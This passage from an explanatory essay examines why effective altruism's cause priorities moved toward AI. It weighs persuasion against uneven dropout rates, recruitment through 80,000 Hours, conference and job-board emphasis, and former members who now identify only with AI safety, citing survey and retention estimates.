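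Some members have described changing their minds. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that the movement's early concern with AI had been "a little bit off-putting", but added, "I was totally wrong about it", eNCA reports. Olvera joined because so few people seemed to care about the global poor, and by 2023 was tracking which countries had rules on AI.

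Members can change their minds about AI without changing their values. Between 2022 and 2024, AI's average rating rose, but agreement that the long-term future is the most important consideration fell slightly, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. This is what one would expect if members had become more worried about AI because of its rapid progress rather than because they gave future generations more weight. Concern about AI and concern for the long-term future still tend to go together, since people who rate AI highly want to give much more to long-term causes.

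None of this shows why people were persuaded. Someone may switch to AI after studying the arguments, making friends who work on it, or noticing where the jobs are. A survey of only which cause people favour would not distinguish between these reasons.

### People who left

People who left in disgust in 2016 were unlikely to answer a survey in 2019. They had probably stopped reading the forums and newsletters that advertised it, and had little reason to answer if they did see it. The matched sample of 184 people has the same limitation, because all of them had stayed for at least two years. People who left might have become less interested in AI or never accepted it as a cause.

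Estimates of how many people leave vary widely. Most of them are old, and date from before the collapse of FTX in 2022:

- Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, counted 38 acquaintances, the count that deliberately ignored changes of cause. Sixteen had been about as committed as someone who gives away half their income, and nine of them still were after five years. Of 22 people at the level of giving a tenth, eight had stayed there.
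- Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, estimated that about 60% of members were still around after four or five years. Matching email addresses gave only 16%, but many people had probably changed their address or not given one.
- In 2014 Giving What We Can estimated that 5.8% of its members stopped donating each year. At that rate, 74% would still be giving after five years (0.942⁵).

Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, reviewed six sets of figures, including Savoie's. He noted that most of Savoie's seven lapsed "50%" members had dropped to the lower level rather than left completely. Todd estimated that over five years about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected members would leave or become less involved. He put the figure at 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged people, and at 40% for members of Giving What We Can who had little other contact with the movement.

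Losing members at this rate would not make effective altruism unusual. *Retention in EA*, a later series of forum posts, compares Todd's 20% with five-year dropout rates of 14% to 26% for vegetarians and 54% for committed participants in a Southern Baptist youth ministry.

The recent figures cover only people who took a pledge. Giving What We Can recorded 1,450 new 10% Pledges in 2023 and 2024, while 103 ended. The number who stopped giving may be higher, because pledgers can stop without telling anyone. *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation Executive Summary* reports that new 10% Pledges grew by another 24% in 2025, and that people who had first tried a temporary pledge were much more likely than average to keep a permanent one.

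Few people seem to leave for a single dramatic reason. Savoie's acquaintances often became less involved when they started work, moved to another city, married or had children. Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, and most reported no significant drift. Those who did report drift mentioned burnout, competing values and losing touch with the community.

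Ordinary departures can change a movement's priorities without anyone changing their mind, if supporters of one cause leave at a higher rate than supporters of another. Suppose 50 members put AI first and 50 put poverty first. If 20% of the AI supporters and 40% of the poverty supporters leave within five years, 40 AI supporters and 30 poverty supporters remain. The share who put poverty first falls from 50% to 43%.

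Todd estimated those rates for two levels of engagement, and nobody has measured dropout by cause well enough to replace them. Moss suggested that researchers take everyone who joined in a given year, estimate how many poverty supporters had probably switched causes, and check whether the number remaining had fallen by more than that. Any extra loss would be people who had left the movement. Moss saw a possible sign of such departures in 2020 among the most engaged members. Recent joiners favored near-term causes much more than longer-standing members did, although persuasion could produce the same pattern.

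### Recruiting for AI from the start

In a survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24, 57% thought they would probably have got involved even if the movement had not done much about the causes they cared about at the time. Another 32% thought they probably would not have, so the movement's choice of causes may have decided whether they joined.

How people became involved also predicted which cause they preferred. After allowing for other differences, Rethink Charity found in 2019 that people who became involved through Giving What We Can were 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty, and those who came through The Life You Can Save, the charity Singer founded, were 16 points more likely. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose the long-term future. The coaches may have persuaded them, or people already interested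 in AI may have been more likely to seek and receive coaching. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices.

80,000 Hours had therefore been a route towards long-term causes for years before April 2025, when its staff announced that they would concentrate on AGI. Until then, a student looking for career advice on its website could at least find a broad comparison of the world's problems. Some effective altruists objected that this comparison was central to the movement, and that 80,000 Hours was now treating it as settled. Others thought the new focus was more honest, because organisers had long judged their success largely by how many people moved into AI careers.

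That defence makes the change look more open, but weaker as evidence that members were persuaded. If organisers counted every move into AI as a success, they had less reason to care whether someone had compared the causes carefully and chosen malaria instead. The 2024 survey came too early to measure how the new focus has affected the movement's membership.

Conferences have also favoured long-term topics, though members disagree about how much. One member went through the programmes for the movement's 2022 conferences and counted about three sessions on AI or other long-term topics for every one on anything else. Another, who looked only at the London conference and left out informal meetings with speakers, found a ratio of four to three. The ratio also depends on whether work on pandemics, which threaten people now, counts as longtermist.

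Jobs probably matter more than talks. A commenter on Elsey and Moss's report complained that AI safety posts increasingly dominated the 80,000 Hours job board. People can still find global health work outside the movement, but they may then have less contact with other effective altruists and eventually stop answering the movement's surveys.

Todd's figures suggest that staying in effective altruism can be closely tied to working for it. Of 24 people who spoke at a 2014 retreat, only one had dropped out by 2020, and 20 were working for effective altruist organisations. About 20% of the rest of the group had dropped out. The speakers were more committed to begin with, so their jobs don't fully explain why they stayed. But organisations also influence who stays when they choose which causes to hire for.

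Coefficient Giving's AI budget has grown enough to change the membership in this way, but nobody has published the figures needed to show that it did, such as how the views of members with paid jobs in the movement differ from those of other members, and how each group's views have changed. Funders may also have followed members' opinions, since AI was already gaining support among the 184 people in the matched sample by 2017, when Coefficient Giving had been funding AI safety for only about two years.

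### Leaving the name behind

Many people who now work on AI safety came through the field's own training programmes, such as BlueDot's, and were never members of the movement, so they neither changed their minds nor replaced anyone. One effective altruist reported meeting several people who had finished a BlueDot course and did not seem to know that existential risk was a concern. The course's introductory reading had covered discrimination, copyright and self-driving cars first.

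Some people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and local groups have changed their names too. This is partly because it is easier to build a broad alliance on AI without an unfamiliar moral philosophy attached. The FTX scandal also gave people a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism. Many of the people Olvera knows who study computer chips, cyberattacks and nuclear risk would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

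Someone who stops calling themselves an effective altruist may have the same aims as before. Todd would not count them as a dropout if they still did work that effective altruists considered valuable, but Wildeford's method would count them as lost if they stopped answering the survey.

Some members nevertheless fear that AI safety will drift from its original purpose. An organisation that wants influence in government may play down existential risk to win allies and hire specialists who know little about it. Staff who care most about preventing extinction may then leave, which makes the next change easier. The organisation could gain the influence it wanted, but its remaining staff might no longer want to use it for the original purpose. Longtermists would then have the same complaint about AI safety that supporters of global health now have about effective altruism.

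The separation will also make future surveys harder to interpret. Suppose a movement has 50 members who put AI first and 50 who put poverty first, and 20 of the AI supporters stop calling themselves effective altruists. The share putting poverty first rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of the remaining 80), though nobody has changed their views or their work. Members could therefore appear to be returning to global poverty even if more people than ever were working on AI.
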